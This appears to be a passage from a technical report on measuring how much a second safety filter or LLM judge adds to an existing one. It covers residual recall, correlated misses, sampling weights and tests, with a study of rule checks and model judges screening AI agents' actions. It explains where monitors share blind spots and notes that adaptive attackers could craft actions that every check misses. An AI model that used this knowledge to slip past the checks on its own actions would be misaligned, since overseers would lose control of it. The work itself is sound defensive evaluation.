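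The flagged cases can show which candidate filter adds more to A. If B and C both run on live traffic without blocking anything, and reviewers label everything that any of the three filters flags, the evaluator will find that B catches 32 harmful requests that A misses and C catches 60. Those counts are correct, but the evaluator still doesn't know how many harmful requests all three filters miss, and so can't calculate either candidate's residual recall or the recall of the stack.

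If reviewers label only the requests that A flags, even the comparison between B and C is misleading. Of the 900 harmful requests that A flags, B catches 768 (85%) and C catches 540 (60%). A already blocks all 900, so B's much higher rate doesn't show that B would add more to A than C would.

### Weighted samples of the traffic that passed

The remedy is to label some of the passed traffic and give those labels more weight. Suppose reviewers label everything A flags and a random 5% of what it passes. They would find about five of A's 100 misses. Each miss they found had a 1 in 20 chance of being selected, so it counts as 20, which gives an estimate of 100 misses and the correct miss rate of 10%. Without the weights, the estimate would be 5 misses out of 905 harmful requests, or 0.6%.

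*PinSieve* uses this method to estimate its miss rate. The system logs the probability q of selecting each item for audit, and each labelled item counts as 1/q items. The estimated miss rate is the total weight of the labelled harmful items that the system passed, divided by the total weight of all labelled harmful items.

A 5% sample is still inefficient. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, finding those five misses would take nearly 50,000 labels. The evaluator can do better by sampling suspicious requests more often, provided that the weights take account of it. Dobi and colleagues draw each piece of content with a probability proportional to

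views × (s + ε),

where s is a risk score from an existing safety model and ε is a small positive constant. An item with four times the chance of selection gets a quarter of the weight, so the risk score affects how precise the estimate is but doesn't bias it. The constant ensures that every item has some chance of selection.

In three policy areas, this raised the share of violating content in the sample by factors of 6.0, 10.8 and 11.4 compared with sampling by views alone. The same factors would cut the 990,000 labels needed to find 100 of A's misses to between 87,000 and 165,000. That is still a lot of labels, but Dobi and colleagues label between 10,000 and 100,000 items a day for each policy area, using a language model that costs about 95% less per label than human review.

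The saving would probably be smaller for A's misses, because the factors come from sampling all content, and a request that A missed may well have a low risk score from other safety models too. Requests that both filters miss are the hardest to find this way. *Streaming Model Cascades for Semantic SQL* (2026), a paper on database queries, explains that if the score is consistently low for one group of positive cases, sampling by score alone never draws them, which biases the estimate of recall. Its solution is to draw part of the sample with equal probability for every record.

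This weighting removes the bias but not the uncertainty. If a request had a 1 in 10,000 chance of selection and turns out to be harmful, it counts as 10,000 harmful requests, and the estimate jumps. *PinSieve* limits extreme weights to prevent this, at the risk of undercounting the misses that were least likely to enter the sample. Relying more heavily on the score can increase the uncertainty. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, using the fourth power of the score instead of the score made the confidence interval 2.9 times wider.

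Labelling errors also matter more when harm is rare. Dobi and colleagues calculate that if 0.1% of content breaks a rule and the labelling model wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, about half of its flags will be wrong. Among the requests that A passes, where about 1 in 9,900 is harmful, the same labelling model would wrongly flag roughly ten harmless requests for each harmful one that A missed.

A standard formula can correct the total for this. If the labelling model has recall r and false-positive rate f, and it labels a share x of the sample as harmful, the true share is (x − f)/(r − f). But the evaluator also needs to know which of the labelled cases are actually harmful before running B and C on them, so people should check every case that the labelling model marks as harmful. These cases are few compared with the whole sample.

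Requests that the labelling model wrongly marks as harmless are harder to deal with. If the model has the same weaknesses as A and B, it will label some of their joint misses as harmless, and weighting cannot recover them. Agarwal and colleagues raise the same concern about human auditors who share a policy, training and tools with the system they check. They suggest using different kinds of evaluators and adversarial test sets, which reduce the problem but don't remove it.

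### Capture–recapture

Capture–recapture seems to offer a way around this labelling, because it estimates the number of unseen cases from the overlap between two samples. Ecologists developed it to count wild animals. They catch, tag and release some animals, then catch a second group and count how many have tags. *Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts* (2022) describes its use with disease records, where two data sources replace the two catches. The results form a two-by-two table in which one cell, the number of cases that neither source recorded, is always unknown.

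With two filters, the reasoning is as follows. A catches 900 harmful requests, and B catches 768 of those, or 85.3%. If B catches the same share of all harmful requests, then its 800 catches must be 85.3% of the total. The estimated total is therefore

900 × 800 / 768 ≈ 938.

The two filters caught 932 different requests between them, so the method estimates that both missed about 6. In fact there are 1,000 harmful requests, so both missed 68.

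The error comes from assuming that A and B are conditionally independent, when B catches only 32% of the requests that A misses. *On the estimation of population size* (2017) notes that positive dependence between two lists is common in public health and demography and makes the estimated total too low. For two filters with recalls r₁ and r₂, the ratio of the estimate to the true total is on average about r₁r₂ divided by the share of harmful requests that both catch. For A and B, that is 0.72/0.768, or 94%.

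For A and C, whose errors are independent, the method gives the correct total of 900 × 600 / 540 = 1,000. But an evaluator who applied it to both pairs would conclude that A and B together miss 0.6% of harmful requests and that A and C together miss 4%. B would look like the better choice because the method doesn't account for the dependence between A and B that makes B worse. The only warning would be that the two pairs give different totals for the same traffic, which means that at least one pair isn't independent.

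The overlap provides only three numbers: the requests that only A catches, those that only B catches, and those that both catch. The evaluator needs all three to estimate A's recall, B's recall and the total, which leaves none for estimating a correlation between A and B. *Estimating the number of entities with vacancies* (2021), which combined two lists of employers with job openings, describes a model of dependence with more parameters than observed counts. Fitting such a model requires further assumptions that the evaluator can't check against the counts.

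*What Prediction Markets Can See* (2026) uses the method sensibly. In a sample of 2,000 markets, one text classifier flagged 49, another flagged 56, and 30 were on both lists. The formula, adjusted for small samples, gives a total of about 91, with a 95% interval from 78 to 104. The two classifiers found 75 different markets, so both would have missed about 16. Positive dependence would make the estimated total too low, so the paper treats it as a diagnostic and not as a count of all such markets. The interval covers only chance variation, so the true total could easily be above 104.

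If an evaluator assumes that dependence is positive, the estimated total is a minimum, so A's recall is at most 900/938, or 96%. That bound is only slightly tighter than the 96.6% obtained by counting just the 932 requests that at least one filter caught.

The method also requires reviewers to remove false flags first. If 100 of 100,000 requests are harmful, each filter has a 1% false-positive rate, and φ between their false flags is 0.40, applying the formula to unchecked flags would give an estimate of about 2,400 harmful requests. Agarwal and colleagues considered using capture–recapture to estimate moderation errors, with audits and user appeals as the two sources, but rejected it. An obviously wrong decision is more likely both to fail an audit and to prompt an appeal, and they judged the resulting estimate too unstable to be useful.

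### Latent-class models

Latent-class models go further and use no true labels. They treat whether each case is harmful as a hidden variable and estimate the base rate, recalls and false-positive rates that best explain how often each combination of verdicts occurs. Medical researchers use them for diseases that have no definitive test. The sheep study that found different dependence among infected and uninfected animals used a latent-class model.

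Two filters can produce four combinations of verdicts, whose shares must add up to 1, so the data supply only three independent numbers (degrees of freedom). *A Bayesian framework for estimating the incremental value of a diagnostic test* (Ling, Pai and colleagues, 2014) counts five unknowns for two tests, even assuming conditional independence: two recalls, two false-positive rates and the base rate. Allowing for dependence raises the total to seven by adding one covariance for harmful cases and one for harmless cases. The evaluator therefore needs outside information about at least two of the unknowns when assuming conditional independence, and at least four when allowing for dependence.

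A third filter helps if the filters are conditionally independent. There are then seven degrees of freedom and seven unknowns, which is the basis of what Fanshawe and colleagues call the "rule of three". But dependence adds unknowns faster than new filters add data:

| Filters | Degrees of freedom | Unknowns if independent | Unknowns with dependence between pairs | Unknowns with any dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
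| 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 | 13 | 15 |
| 4 | 15 | 9 | 21 | 31 |
| 5 | 31 | 11 | 31 | 63 |

With k filters, there are 2ᵏ − 1 degrees of freedom, but a model that allows any form of dependence has 2ᵏ⁺¹ − 1 unknowns, so adding filters can never close the gap. If dependence exists only between pairs, five filters provide as many degrees of freedom as there are unknowns. Even then, the answer may not be unique, and the verdicts alone couldn't prove that there was no dependence among three or more filters.

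Another way to get more data is to use two populations with different base rates. Two conditionally independent filters would then provide six degrees of freedom for six unknowns, as long as each filter has the same recall and false-positive rate in both populations. *Diagnostic accuracy of three tests for Salmonella Typhi infection in adult patients* lists these conditions for medical tests. Equal recall would be hard to defend for two streams of chatbot traffic, because the stream with more harmful requests would probably also contain different kinds of harmful requests.

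The Salmonella study had one population and three tests, and it assumed conditional independence because the tests detect different antigens or antibodies. That difference may not be enough to make the tests conditionally independent, because even tests that work differently may all be better at detecting severe cases. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* also raises this possibility.

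Wrongly assuming independence can make a new test look more useful than it is. Ling and colleagues simulated 1,000 datasets of 1,000 patients, in which a new test had higher sensitivity and specificity than an old one but was moderately dependent on it. They measured how much the new test widened the gap between the predicted probabilities of disease for people with and without it. The true improvement was 0.24, but a model that assumed independence typically estimated it at 0.41. An evaluator who fitted such a model to the verdicts of A and B would risk the same mistake.

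In *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026) prove a more general limit for language models used as classifiers. If the models' errors can depend on each other in any way, their verdicts alone are consistent with every base rate from 0% to 100%. This is because each combination of verdicts could be equally common among harmful and harmless cases. Changing the share of harmful cases would then leave the frequency of each combination the same, so the verdicts can't reveal that share. Adding more models or repeating the same question doesn't remove this limit.

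Outside information about a filter's accuracy helps narrow down the base rate. Chen and colleagues show that if a filter has recall of at least a, flags at most a share f of harmless cases, and flags a share w of all traffic, the base rate lies between (w − f)/(1 − f) and w/a, where these are between 0 and 1. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, filter A flags 1.089% of traffic. If the operator knows that A's recall is at least 85% and its false-positive rate is at most 1%, the operator can conclude that between 0.09% and 1.28% of requests are harmful. The upper bound is about 14 times the lower one, and the operator needs labelled cases to establish the two accuracy limits.

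## Measuring what a new detector adds

With a set of labelled harmful cases, an evaluator can easily count how many of A's misses each candidate catches. This count usually uses far fewer cases than the test set contains, because it includes only the ones A missed.

Many evaluations omit this count. *Systematic reviews and meta-analyses addressing comparative test accuracy questions*, a paper on medical tests, points out that judging a test with 70% sensitivity on its own ignores the possibility that existing tests also detect 70% of patients. Xie, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing the need for economic modelling*, ask researchers to state whether a new test would replace an existing one, come before it to decide who needs it, or be added to it. Comparing B's 80% recall directly with A's 90% makes sense only if B would replace A.

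### Running both filters on the same cases

The evaluator first freezes the deployed filter, keeping its model version, threshold, prompt and any written policy unchanged throughout the test. The candidate's threshold also needs to be final before the test, because tuning it on the test cases would make the candidate look better than it is.

Both filters then judge every labelled case, including the ones that A blocks, and the evaluator records each pair of verdicts. Testing A on one set of cases and B on another would give their separate miss rates but not the joint miss rate. Suppose that the test set contains 560 harmful requests and that the three filters perform exactly as in the worked example, rounded to whole requests:

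| Candidate | Only the candidate catches | Both miss | Only A catches | Both catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **B** | 18 | 38 | 74 | 430 |
| **C** | 34 | 22 | 202 | 302 |

A misses 56 requests in either row. Residual recall is the first count divided by 56, and the joint miss rate is the second divided by 560. All four counts go into φ. With approximate 95% confidence intervals, the results are:

| Candidate | Residual recall | Joint miss rate with A | φ with A |
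|---|---|---|---|
| **B** | 32% (21% to 45%) | 6.8% (5.0% to 9.2%) | 0.40 (0.30 to 0.50) |
| **C** | 61% (48% to 72%) | 3.9% (2.6% to 5.9%) | 0.00 (−0.08 to 0.08) |

Standard software gives intervals for the first two, which are simple proportions. For φ, the evaluator can use a bootstrap, which means drawing 560 cases at random from the test set, allowing repeats, recalculating φ, and doing this several thousand times. The interval is the range that covers the middle 95% of the results. If the test set contains several rewordings of the same request, the bootstrap should draw all of them together, because they aren't separate evidence. Cases from a weighted sample keep their weights throughout.

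### Which statistic answers which question

Residual recall is the statistic to use for choosing between B and C. Multiplying it by A's miss rate gives the gain in the stack's recall, which is 3.2 percentage points for B and 6 for C. Correlation between the filters makes this gain smaller, but Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) note in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, a study of seven safeguards tested on two language models, that it is still positive whenever the second filter blocks anything that the first lets through.

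The evaluator needs the joint miss rate to find out how much harm still gets past both filters. Research on combining classifiers has a similar statistic, the double-fault rate, which *A Survey on Epistemic (Model) Uncertainty in Supervised Learning* (2021) defines as the share of all cases that both classifiers get wrong. *Diversity of Ensembles for Data Stream Classification* (2019) explains that this statistic is used because detecting simultaneous errors matters more than knowing when both classifiers are right.

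On harmful cases alone, the double-fault rate is the joint miss rate. On a mixed test set, it also includes harmless cases that both filters flag. With 1,000 harmful and 9,000 harmless requests, and a φ of 0.40 in both classes, A and B would have 68 joint misses and about 37 joint false flags. The double-fault rate would be about 1%, though 6.8% of the harmful requests would get past both filters.

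φ shows whether the filters miss the same requests more often than chance would produce. To compare pairs, the evaluator can divide it by its maximum, which depends on the two miss rates. Olivier and Bell (2013), in *Effect Sizes for 2×2 Contingency Tables*, mention that this ratio needs caution when those rates are far apart.

Olivier and Bell prefer the odds ratio, which the miss rates don't limit in this way. A misses 100 of the original 1,000 requests. B misses 68 of those and catches 32, so its odds of a miss are 68/32, or about 2.1. Among the 900 requests that A catches, B's odds of a miss are 132/768, or about 0.17. Dividing the first figure by the second gives an odds ratio of about 12.4, whereas independent errors would give 1. The odds ratio measures association well, but an evaluator would also need both miss rates to work out how many requests get past both detectors.

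Yang proposes a statistic that is easier to explain to an operator, the number of multiplication-equivalent layers. It is the number of independent filters, all with the same miss rate, that would let through as much as the real stack does. That common miss rate, g, is the geometric mean of the real ones, and the number of layers is

n = ln(m) / ln(g).

For A and B, g is √(0.1 × 0.2), or 14.1%, and m is 6.8%, which gives n = 1.37. Two filters with independent errors would give n = 2.

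The pair would score 1.18 even if B caught none of A's misses. The joint miss rate can't exceed the smaller of the two miss rates, so n can't fall below ln(0.1)/ln(g) for this pair. This floor equals 1 only when both miss rates are the same. Yang therefore reports the floor next to every value, along with how far the value is from the floor toward full independence, which is 24% of the way for A and B.

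| Statistic | A and B | A and C | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Residual recall** | 32% | 60% | How many of A's misses would the candidate catch? |
| **Joint miss rate** | 6.8% | 4% | How much harm gets past both? |
| **φ** | 0.40 | 0 | Do the misses overlap more than chance predicts? |
| **φ / maximum φ** | 0.60 | 0 | How close is φ to the highest value possible? |
| **Odds ratio** | 12.4 | 1 | How much do the odds of a miss rise when A misses? |
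| **Multiplication-equivalent layers (floor)** | 1.37 (1.18) | 2 (1.43) | How many independent filters is the pair worth? |

The last four rows measure dependence, which is a poor guide to whether a candidate is worth adding. A filter that caught a random 10% of harmful requests would have a φ of 0 with A and 2 multiplication-equivalent layers, but it would catch only a tenth of A's misses.

Some of these statistics can also become undefined when a filter hardly ever misses. If A missed nothing in the test, φ would be zero divided by zero. Alotaibi and Ahmed chose a weakly protected model as their main target because correlations between safeguards that almost never fail are undefined rather than small.

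### A measurement on agent actions

Yang applied these statistics to checks on AI agents' actions. The test set has 1,119 actions, of which 560 are labelled "block", 379 "allow" and 180 "warn". Yang counted misses only on the "block" actions. The checks are the 174 pattern-matching rules described earlier and four language models acting as judges: OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5.

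The actions come from three collections. The developers tuned the rules on the first, which has 300 actions. The same project later wrote another 630, and added rules when one of these revealed a gap. The remaining 189 concern cloud systems and software infrastructure, which the rules weren't written for. A language model helped write this collection, and a person relabelled the actions without seeing the original labels. Only actions whose two labels agreed were kept, so the collection probably contains few borderline cases.

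The judges read each action without its human-written description, because 126 of the 560 descriptions of harmful actions contained a word that revealed the threat. In a separate test, a fifth judge, from DeepSeek, missed five harmful actions in the cloud collection when it read them without the descriptions and none when it read them with the descriptions. Hints like these in a test set could hide a filter's misses, including those it shares with other filters.

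A judge or rule can also return "review", which sends the action to a human. The results below count this as a miss unless stated otherwise. Opus missed 61 of the 560 harmful actions, and the other four checks differed greatly in how many of those 61 they caught:

| Check added to Opus | Recall alone | Opus's misses caught | φ with Opus | Multiplication-equivalent layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 86% | 54 (89%) | −0.02 | 2.09 |
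| GPT-5.5 | 90% | 34 (56%) | 0.40 | 1.34 |
| Haiku | 86% | 26 (43%) | 0.45 | 1.32 |
| Sonnet | 81% | 8 (13%) | 0.60 | 1.22 |

Haiku and the rules have almost the same recall on their own, but the rules caught about twice as many of the cases Opus missed. GPT-5.5 has the highest recall of the four detectors, but adding it to Opus helped much less than adding the rules.

The other pairs follow the same pattern. Any two of the four judges are worth between 1.22 and 1.44 layers, above floors of 1.02 to 1.17. The rules paired with any one judge are worth 1.86 to 2.09, above floors of 1.01 to 1.09. φ ranges from 0.33 to 0.60 for pairs of judges and from −0.03 to 0.05 for the rules paired with a judge. All four judges together are worth only 1.65 layers.

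Using judges from different companies helped little. The DeepSeek judge, tested on two of the three collections, formed pairs worth 1.26 to 1.34 layers with the other judges and 1.83 with the rules. On harmless actions, however, DeepSeek and the rules tended to make the same mistakes. Each wrongly flagged 17 of 246 actions, and six of these were the same, for a φ of about 0.3. Six shared errors are too few to support a strong conclusion, but they are another reason to measure harmless cases separately.

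Yang also measured what each check adds to a larger stack. Thirty-two harmful actions got past all three Claude judges. GPT-5.5 caught 13 of these, and the rules caught 28. GPT-5.5 has higher recall than the rules, so an operator who picked the fourth check by recall alone would have chosen the one that added less.

Improving a check's own score may not help the stack either. Extra rules for cloud systems cut the rule check's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but they caught nothing that any combination of three judges had missed. On the cloud collection, all four judges already caught every harmful action that the extra rules newly caught. A crude list of 50 patterns, which missed 86% of harmful actions on its own, caught a few that the judges missed. Yang tested only one set of extra rules, and it newly caught fewer than 20 harmful actions, so other additions might do better.

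The extra rules also raised φ between the rules and each judge on the cloud collection, for example from 0.18 to 0.27 with Sonnet, although the number of joint misses stayed the same. The extra rules removed only misses that the judges didn't share, so shared misses made up a larger proportion of the rules' remaining misses. A rise in φ after an update therefore doesn't always mean the stack has become worse.

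### Weaker results on outside data

The contrast between rules and judges is less clear where the rules are weak. On the cloud collection, the rules missed 46 of 87 harmful actions (53%), compared with about 6% on the other two collections. The rules with one judge were worth 1.75 to 2.05 layers there, but the floors were high, at 1.54 to 1.73, so the data can't separate independence from heavy overlap. Yang also compared stacks of the rules and a judge with stacks of two judges. On the 630-action collection, the stacks with rules let through significantly fewer harmful actions in all 12 comparisons. On the cloud collection, they did better in only one comparison, and the stacks of two judges did better in nine.

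All three collections come from the project that built the rules. To test the result on outside data, Yang ran the rules and three judges on 558 risky code snippets from RedCode-Exec, another team's benchmark. All four missed most of the snippets (431 for the rules and between 336 and 407 for the judges). The rules with a judge were only 43% to 49% of the way from the floor to independence, compared with 86% to 110% on the original data. (Values above 100% mean that the pair did slightly better than independence predicts.) Pairs of judges were at 11% to 19%, so pairing the rules with a judge still came closer to independence than pairing two judges. But multiplying the miss rates of the rules and a judge would have underestimated their combined miss rate by several percentage points.

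None of these tests involved an attacker who adapts to the checks. An attacker who knows the rules can word an action so that no pattern matches, and can also write text meant to fool the judges. A pair worth nearly two layers on a fixed test set could be worth much less against an attacker looking for actions that both miss. Yang also couldn't establish how much of the overlap between judges arose because some actions are harder to recognise than others.

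### How many cases the evaluator needs

Only the deployed filter's misses provide evidence about residual recall. If a candidate catches a share r of n such misses, the 95% interval extends roughly

1.96 × √(r(1 − r)/n)

on either side of r. With 560 harmful requests, A misses 56, and B's residual recall of 32% is known to within about 12 percentage points. The other 504 requests don't narrow that interval at all.

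Estimating residual recall to within 5 percentage points takes about 334 misses, or about 3,300 harmful requests. If A had 99% recall, the evaluator would need about 33,000 harmful requests. In the bowel cancer data from Fanshawe and colleagues, the second stool test's residual recall was 0 out of 1, with an interval from 0% to 97.5%.

If the aim is only to choose between B and C, fewer cases will do. The evaluator runs both candidates on the same misses and sets aside every request that both catch or both fail to catch, because those requests don't favour either candidate. Suppose that the 56 misses divide as follows:

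| | C catches | C misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **B catches** | 11 | 7 | 18 |
| **B misses** | 23 | 15 | 38 |
| **Total** | 34 | 22 | 56 |

McNemar's test, the standard test for paired yes-or-no results, compares the 23 requests that only C catches with the 7 that only B catches. The test statistic is the difference between the two counts divided by the square root of their sum, (23 − 7)/√30, or 2.9. If B and C had the same residual recall, each of these 30 requests would be as likely to be caught by B alone as by C alone, and a split this uneven would be very unlikely (p ≈ 0.003).

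Comparing the stacks A+B and A+C on all 560 requests gives the same result as comparing them only on the requests A misses, because both stacks catch everything A catches. Comparing B and C alone on all 560 requests would be a mistake. B catches 448 and C catches 336, so B would be significantly better in that test, but the difference doesn't measure what either adds to A.

The version of the McNemar test matters when there are few cases. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, compared five versions. The exact version, traditionally advised for small samples, adds up the probabilities of all splits at least as uneven as the observed one. They found it too cautious and recommend the mid-p version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact p-value. In 9,595 scenarios with no real difference, the mid-p test's false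 alarm rate never exceeded the intended 5%.

The choice between the exact p-value and the mid-p value can change whether a result is statistically significant, even in a fairly large sample. In one example, 161 cancer patients had a treatment after a transplant. Sixteen went from an incomplete to a complete response, and six went the other way. The exact p-value is 0.053 and the mid-p value is 0.035, on opposite sides of the usual 0.05 threshold.

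With 200 harmful requests instead of 560, A would miss 20. If B alone caught two of these, C alone caught eight, and both caught another four, C would have caught twice as many as B (12 against 6). But the mid-p value would be 0.065, so the evaluator couldn't rule out chance. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference between B and C, the evaluator needs roughly 50 of A's misses, or 500 harmful requests, if B's and C's catches among those misses are independent.

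McNemar's test isn't much help for deciding whether to add B. Under the OR rule, adding a filter can't lose any catches, so every difference between A alone and A with B favours the combination. Six new catches and no losses give an exact p-value of 0.03, whether A missed 60 cases or 6,000. The operator needs to know how large the gain is, which the interval around residual recall shows.

### Zero joint misses and undetected correlation

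On the collection used to tune the rules, the rules and each judge had no joint misses among 129 harmful actions, but the exact 95% interval for the joint miss rate still extends to 2.8%.

If a referral to a human counts as a catch, the rules missed eight of the 129, and every judge caught all eight. That result is compatible with a residual recall as low as 63%. A judge that catches 90% of the rules' misses on average would catch all eight about 43% of the time. The number of multiplication-equivalent layers cannot be estimated here because the logarithm of zero is undefined, so Yang gives only lower limits, from 1.39 to 1.56.

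A correlation that isn't statistically significant is weak evidence of independence for the same reason. Tests on all 560 harmful actions found no significant correlation between the rules and any of the four judges, but with so few joint misses, a test could easily fail to detect a correlation large enough to matter.

To show that two filters are close to independent, an evaluator needs an equivalence test, which reverses the burden of proof. The evaluator first chooses a range of dependence small enough to ignore, and the filters pass only if the whole confidence interval lies inside it. Yang set the range at odds ratios from 0.5 to 2 before calculating any equivalence result, though after seeing the odds ratios from an earlier set of verdicts. Counting referrals as catches, the 90% intervals were:

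| Rules with | Odds ratio, 90% interval |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.31 to 10.02 |
| Haiku | 0.56 to 2.32 |
| Opus | 0.37 to 1.79 |
| Sonnet | 0.36 to 1.35 |

None of the four pairs passed. Three had too little data to pass even if the odds ratio had been exactly 1. When referrals were counted as misses, the interval for Sonnet was 0.51 to 1.59, inside the range, but the result didn't hold after correction for testing four pairs.

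Yang tried a second criterion, that φ should be between −0.30 and 0.30. All four pairs met it, but so did GPT-5.5 and Sonnet, two judges with an odds ratio of 8.5. Under the test plan, which was set in advance, a criterion that such a pair could meet would prove nothing, so Yang discarded the φ criterion and concluded that independence was not established.

Passing the equivalence test would not have ruled out some dependence between A and B. With an odds ratio of 2, they would miss 3.2% of harmful requests together, over 50% more than the 2% expected if they were independent. Before running an equivalence test, an evaluator should convert the chosen range of odds ratios into joint miss rates and check that the operator could accept the highest one.

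The 560 cases are enough to support choosing C over B without an equivalence test, though they don't prove that C and A are independent. Even if φ between A and B were only 0.30, the lowest value in its interval, C would be the better choice as long as its φ with A was below about 0.11. The interval for φ between A and C ends at 0.08.

### Referrals to a human and changes of model

Whether the evaluator counts a referral to a human as a catch or a miss can change which filter looks better. GPT-5.5 returned "review" on 47 of the 560 harmful actions, the rules on 3, and the other judges on 2 to 17. With referrals counted as catches, GPT-5.5 missed 8 actions (1.4%) and was by far the most accurate check. Counting them as misses raised its total to 55 (9.8%), similar to Opus.

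The same choice affects what to add to the three Claude judges:

| | Referral counts as a catch | Referral counts as a miss |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful actions that all three judges miss** | 26 | 32 |
| **Caught by adding GPT-5.5** | 21 | 13 |
| **Caught by adding the rules** | 22 | 28 |

GPT-5.5 and the rules are almost equal in the first column, but the rules are clearly better in the second. Eight of the 21 catches credited to GPT-5.5 in the first column were referrals. Yang lists five conclusions that changed with the scoring, and in all five, counting referrals as catches made GPT-5.5 look better.

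The right column to use depends on the deployment. If a person reviews every referred action before it runs, it is reasonable to count referrals as catches, though the study didn't measure the reviewer's mistakes. Without that review, a referral doesn't stop the action. An evaluator who doesn't yet know how the operator will handle referrals should calculate the results both ways.

The other problem was that Yang requested Opus 5 for 112 batches of actions, but the provider used the older Opus 4.8 for 50 of them. In 36 of the 50, the only sign of the substitution was the log field that records which model answered each call. Opus 4.8 judged 79% of the harmful actions in the cloud collection and 32% of those in the tuning collection, so comparing the collections partly meant comparing two models.

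Yang expected substitutions to be rare and had planned to keep only the batches from the version that answered the most. That would have left 279 of the 560 harmful actions, so Yang kept all the batches and also analysed the two versions separately. The correlation with the rules was close to zero for both.

Other figures changed much more between versions. If referrals count as catches, Sonnet 5 missed 95 harmful actions and wrongly flagged 4 of the 379 harmless ones. In a repeat with fixed versions, the older Sonnet 4.6 missed 21 and wrongly flagged 76. The same recorded version could also give different results when the actions were sent to it differently. Opus 4.8 missed 48 harmful actions in an early run and 72 in the repeat.

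The pattern of dependence was more stable. In the repeat, with referrals again counted as misses, pairs of judges were worth 1.20 to 1.37 layers, and the rules paired with a judge were worth 1.88 to 2.18. An operator who changes a judge's version or prompt might therefore expect a similar pattern, but would need to rerun the test to know how many harmful actions the new stack lets through.

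## Comparing stacks at the same false-positive rate

Residual recall measures how many of A's misses a candidate filter catches, but not how many more harmless requests it blocks. Under the OR rule, recall rises if the candidate flags even one harmful request that A misses. A program that flagged 1% of requests at random would raise recall from 90% to 90.1%, but it would also raise the false-positive rate from 1% to 1.99%.

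The operator could also catch more harmful content without adding another filter, by loosening A's threshold and accepting the same extra false positives. The fair comparison for a stack is therefore A alone, at the threshold where its false-positive rate matches the stack's.

### What a looser threshold would have caught

Suppose again that φ among harmless requests is 0.40 for A and B and zero for A and C, so that the two stacks have false-positive rates of 1.59% and 1.99%. Suppose also that A's own recall would rise to 92% at a false-positive rate of 1.59%, and to 93% at 1.99%. (These recalls are invented too.)

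| Stack | False-positive rate | Recall of the stack | Recall of A alone at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A with B** | 1.59% | 93.2% | 92% |
| **A with C** | 1.99% | 96% | 93% |

Per 1,000 harmful requests, adding B catches 32 that A misses, but loosening A to the same false-positive rate as that stack would catch 20 more without B. Adding C catches 60 that A misses, compared with 30 more from loosening A to match that stack. The net gain is 12 requests for B and 30 for C. C is still the better choice, but both add much less than their residual recall suggests.

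If 100 of 100,000 requests are harmful, adding C catches six more harmful requests and blocks 989 more harmless ones, so fewer than 1% of the additional blocks are correct. Loosening A would also block 989 more harmless requests but catch only three more harmful ones, and an operator might reasonably decide against both changes.

If A were a fixed set of rules, it would have no threshold to loosen, but the evaluator could still compare B with C fairly by adjusting their thresholds until both stacks had the same false-positive rate.

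### Running the comparison

The evaluator first sets a false-positive budget for the whole stack, say 1%, then resets every threshold to meet it. Under the OR rule, many pairs of thresholds meet the budget. Karne sets both monitors at the same percentile of their scores on harmless prompts, choosing the loosest percentile at which the pair flags no more than 1% of those prompts. If the false flags are independent, each monitor can flag about 0.5% of harmless prompts. If φ is 0.40, more of the false flags coincide, so each monitor can flag about 0.63%.

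Both filters now run at stricter thresholds than before, so both catch less. Suppose A's recall is 86% and C's is 50%, each at a false-positive rate of 0.5%. Together they have a recall of 93%, compared with 90% for A alone with the same false-positive budget. Now suppose A's recall is 87.5% and B's is 75%, each at a false-positive rate of 0.63%. If φ among harmful requests stays at 0.40, the pair has a recall of about 91%.

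These results depend on how steeply recall falls as the threshold tightens. If C caught less than about 29% of harmful requests at the stricter threshold, A with C would do worse than A alone. An evaluator who added C at its old threshold would still have seen a six-point gain.

An uneven split of the budget is sometimes better than an equal one. The evaluator can search over uneven splits, but needs separate harmful cases for the search, because the best of many splits will look better than it is on the cases used to choose it.

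The harmless sample also has to be large enough. If a threshold flags 100 of 10,000 harmless prompts, its true false-positive rate is between about 0.8% and 1.2%. At a budget of 0.1%, only ten prompts are flagged, and the range is roughly 0.05% to 0.18%. Testing the stack on a second harmless sample shows whether it meets its budget. Some filters can't hit a chosen rate. The scores of gpt-oss-safeguard cluster so close to 1 that when Karne aimed for false-positive rates of 5% and 10%, the actual rates were 4.0% and 7.2%.

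With the thresholds set, the evaluator runs the stack and the alternative on the same harmful cases and compares their miss rates. McNemar's test was of little use for comparing A with an OR stack at unchanged thresholds, but it is useful here because the stack can now miss cases that A alone catches. On 560 harmful requests, A with C would catch about 28 that A alone misses and miss about 11 that A alone catches at its looser threshold. A difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance (p ≈ 0.01).

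The last step is to repeat the comparison on other harmless traffic, since a false-positive budget that holds on one collection can be far exceeded on another. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, one probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary coding prompts but 6.7% of harmless questions about cybersecurity. Leong (2026) found in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* that a classifier built on the language model DeBERTa scored 62% of the creative-writing prompts in a supposedly harmless collection as unsafe.

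New traffic can also change which filter leaks fewer requests. In Karne's threshold tests on WildChat, gpt-oss-safeguard leaked 162 requests and WildGuard leaked 177. With thresholds reset to flag 1% of LMSYS-Chat-1M, gpt-oss-safeguard leaked 270 and WildGuard leaked 258.

### Twenty-one pairs of monitors

Karne made the equal-budget comparison for every pair of the seven monitors, again counting leaks among the 344 requests that Gemma answers only in softer wording. Six of the 21 pairs give a fair picture of the range:

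| Pair | Leaks, each monitor at its own 1% (stack's false-positive rate) | Leaks, OR rule at a shared 1% | Leaks, averaged ranks at 1% | Leaks, better monitor alone at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard, gpt-oss-safeguard | 108 (1.8%) | 163 | 133 | 153 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, Latent Guard | 118 (1.8%) | 190 | 211 | 153 |
| WildGuard, Qwen3Guard | 166 (1.5%) | 203 | 181 | 177 |
| Llama Guard 3, gpt-oss-safeguard | 144 (1.7%) | 216 | 305 | 153 |
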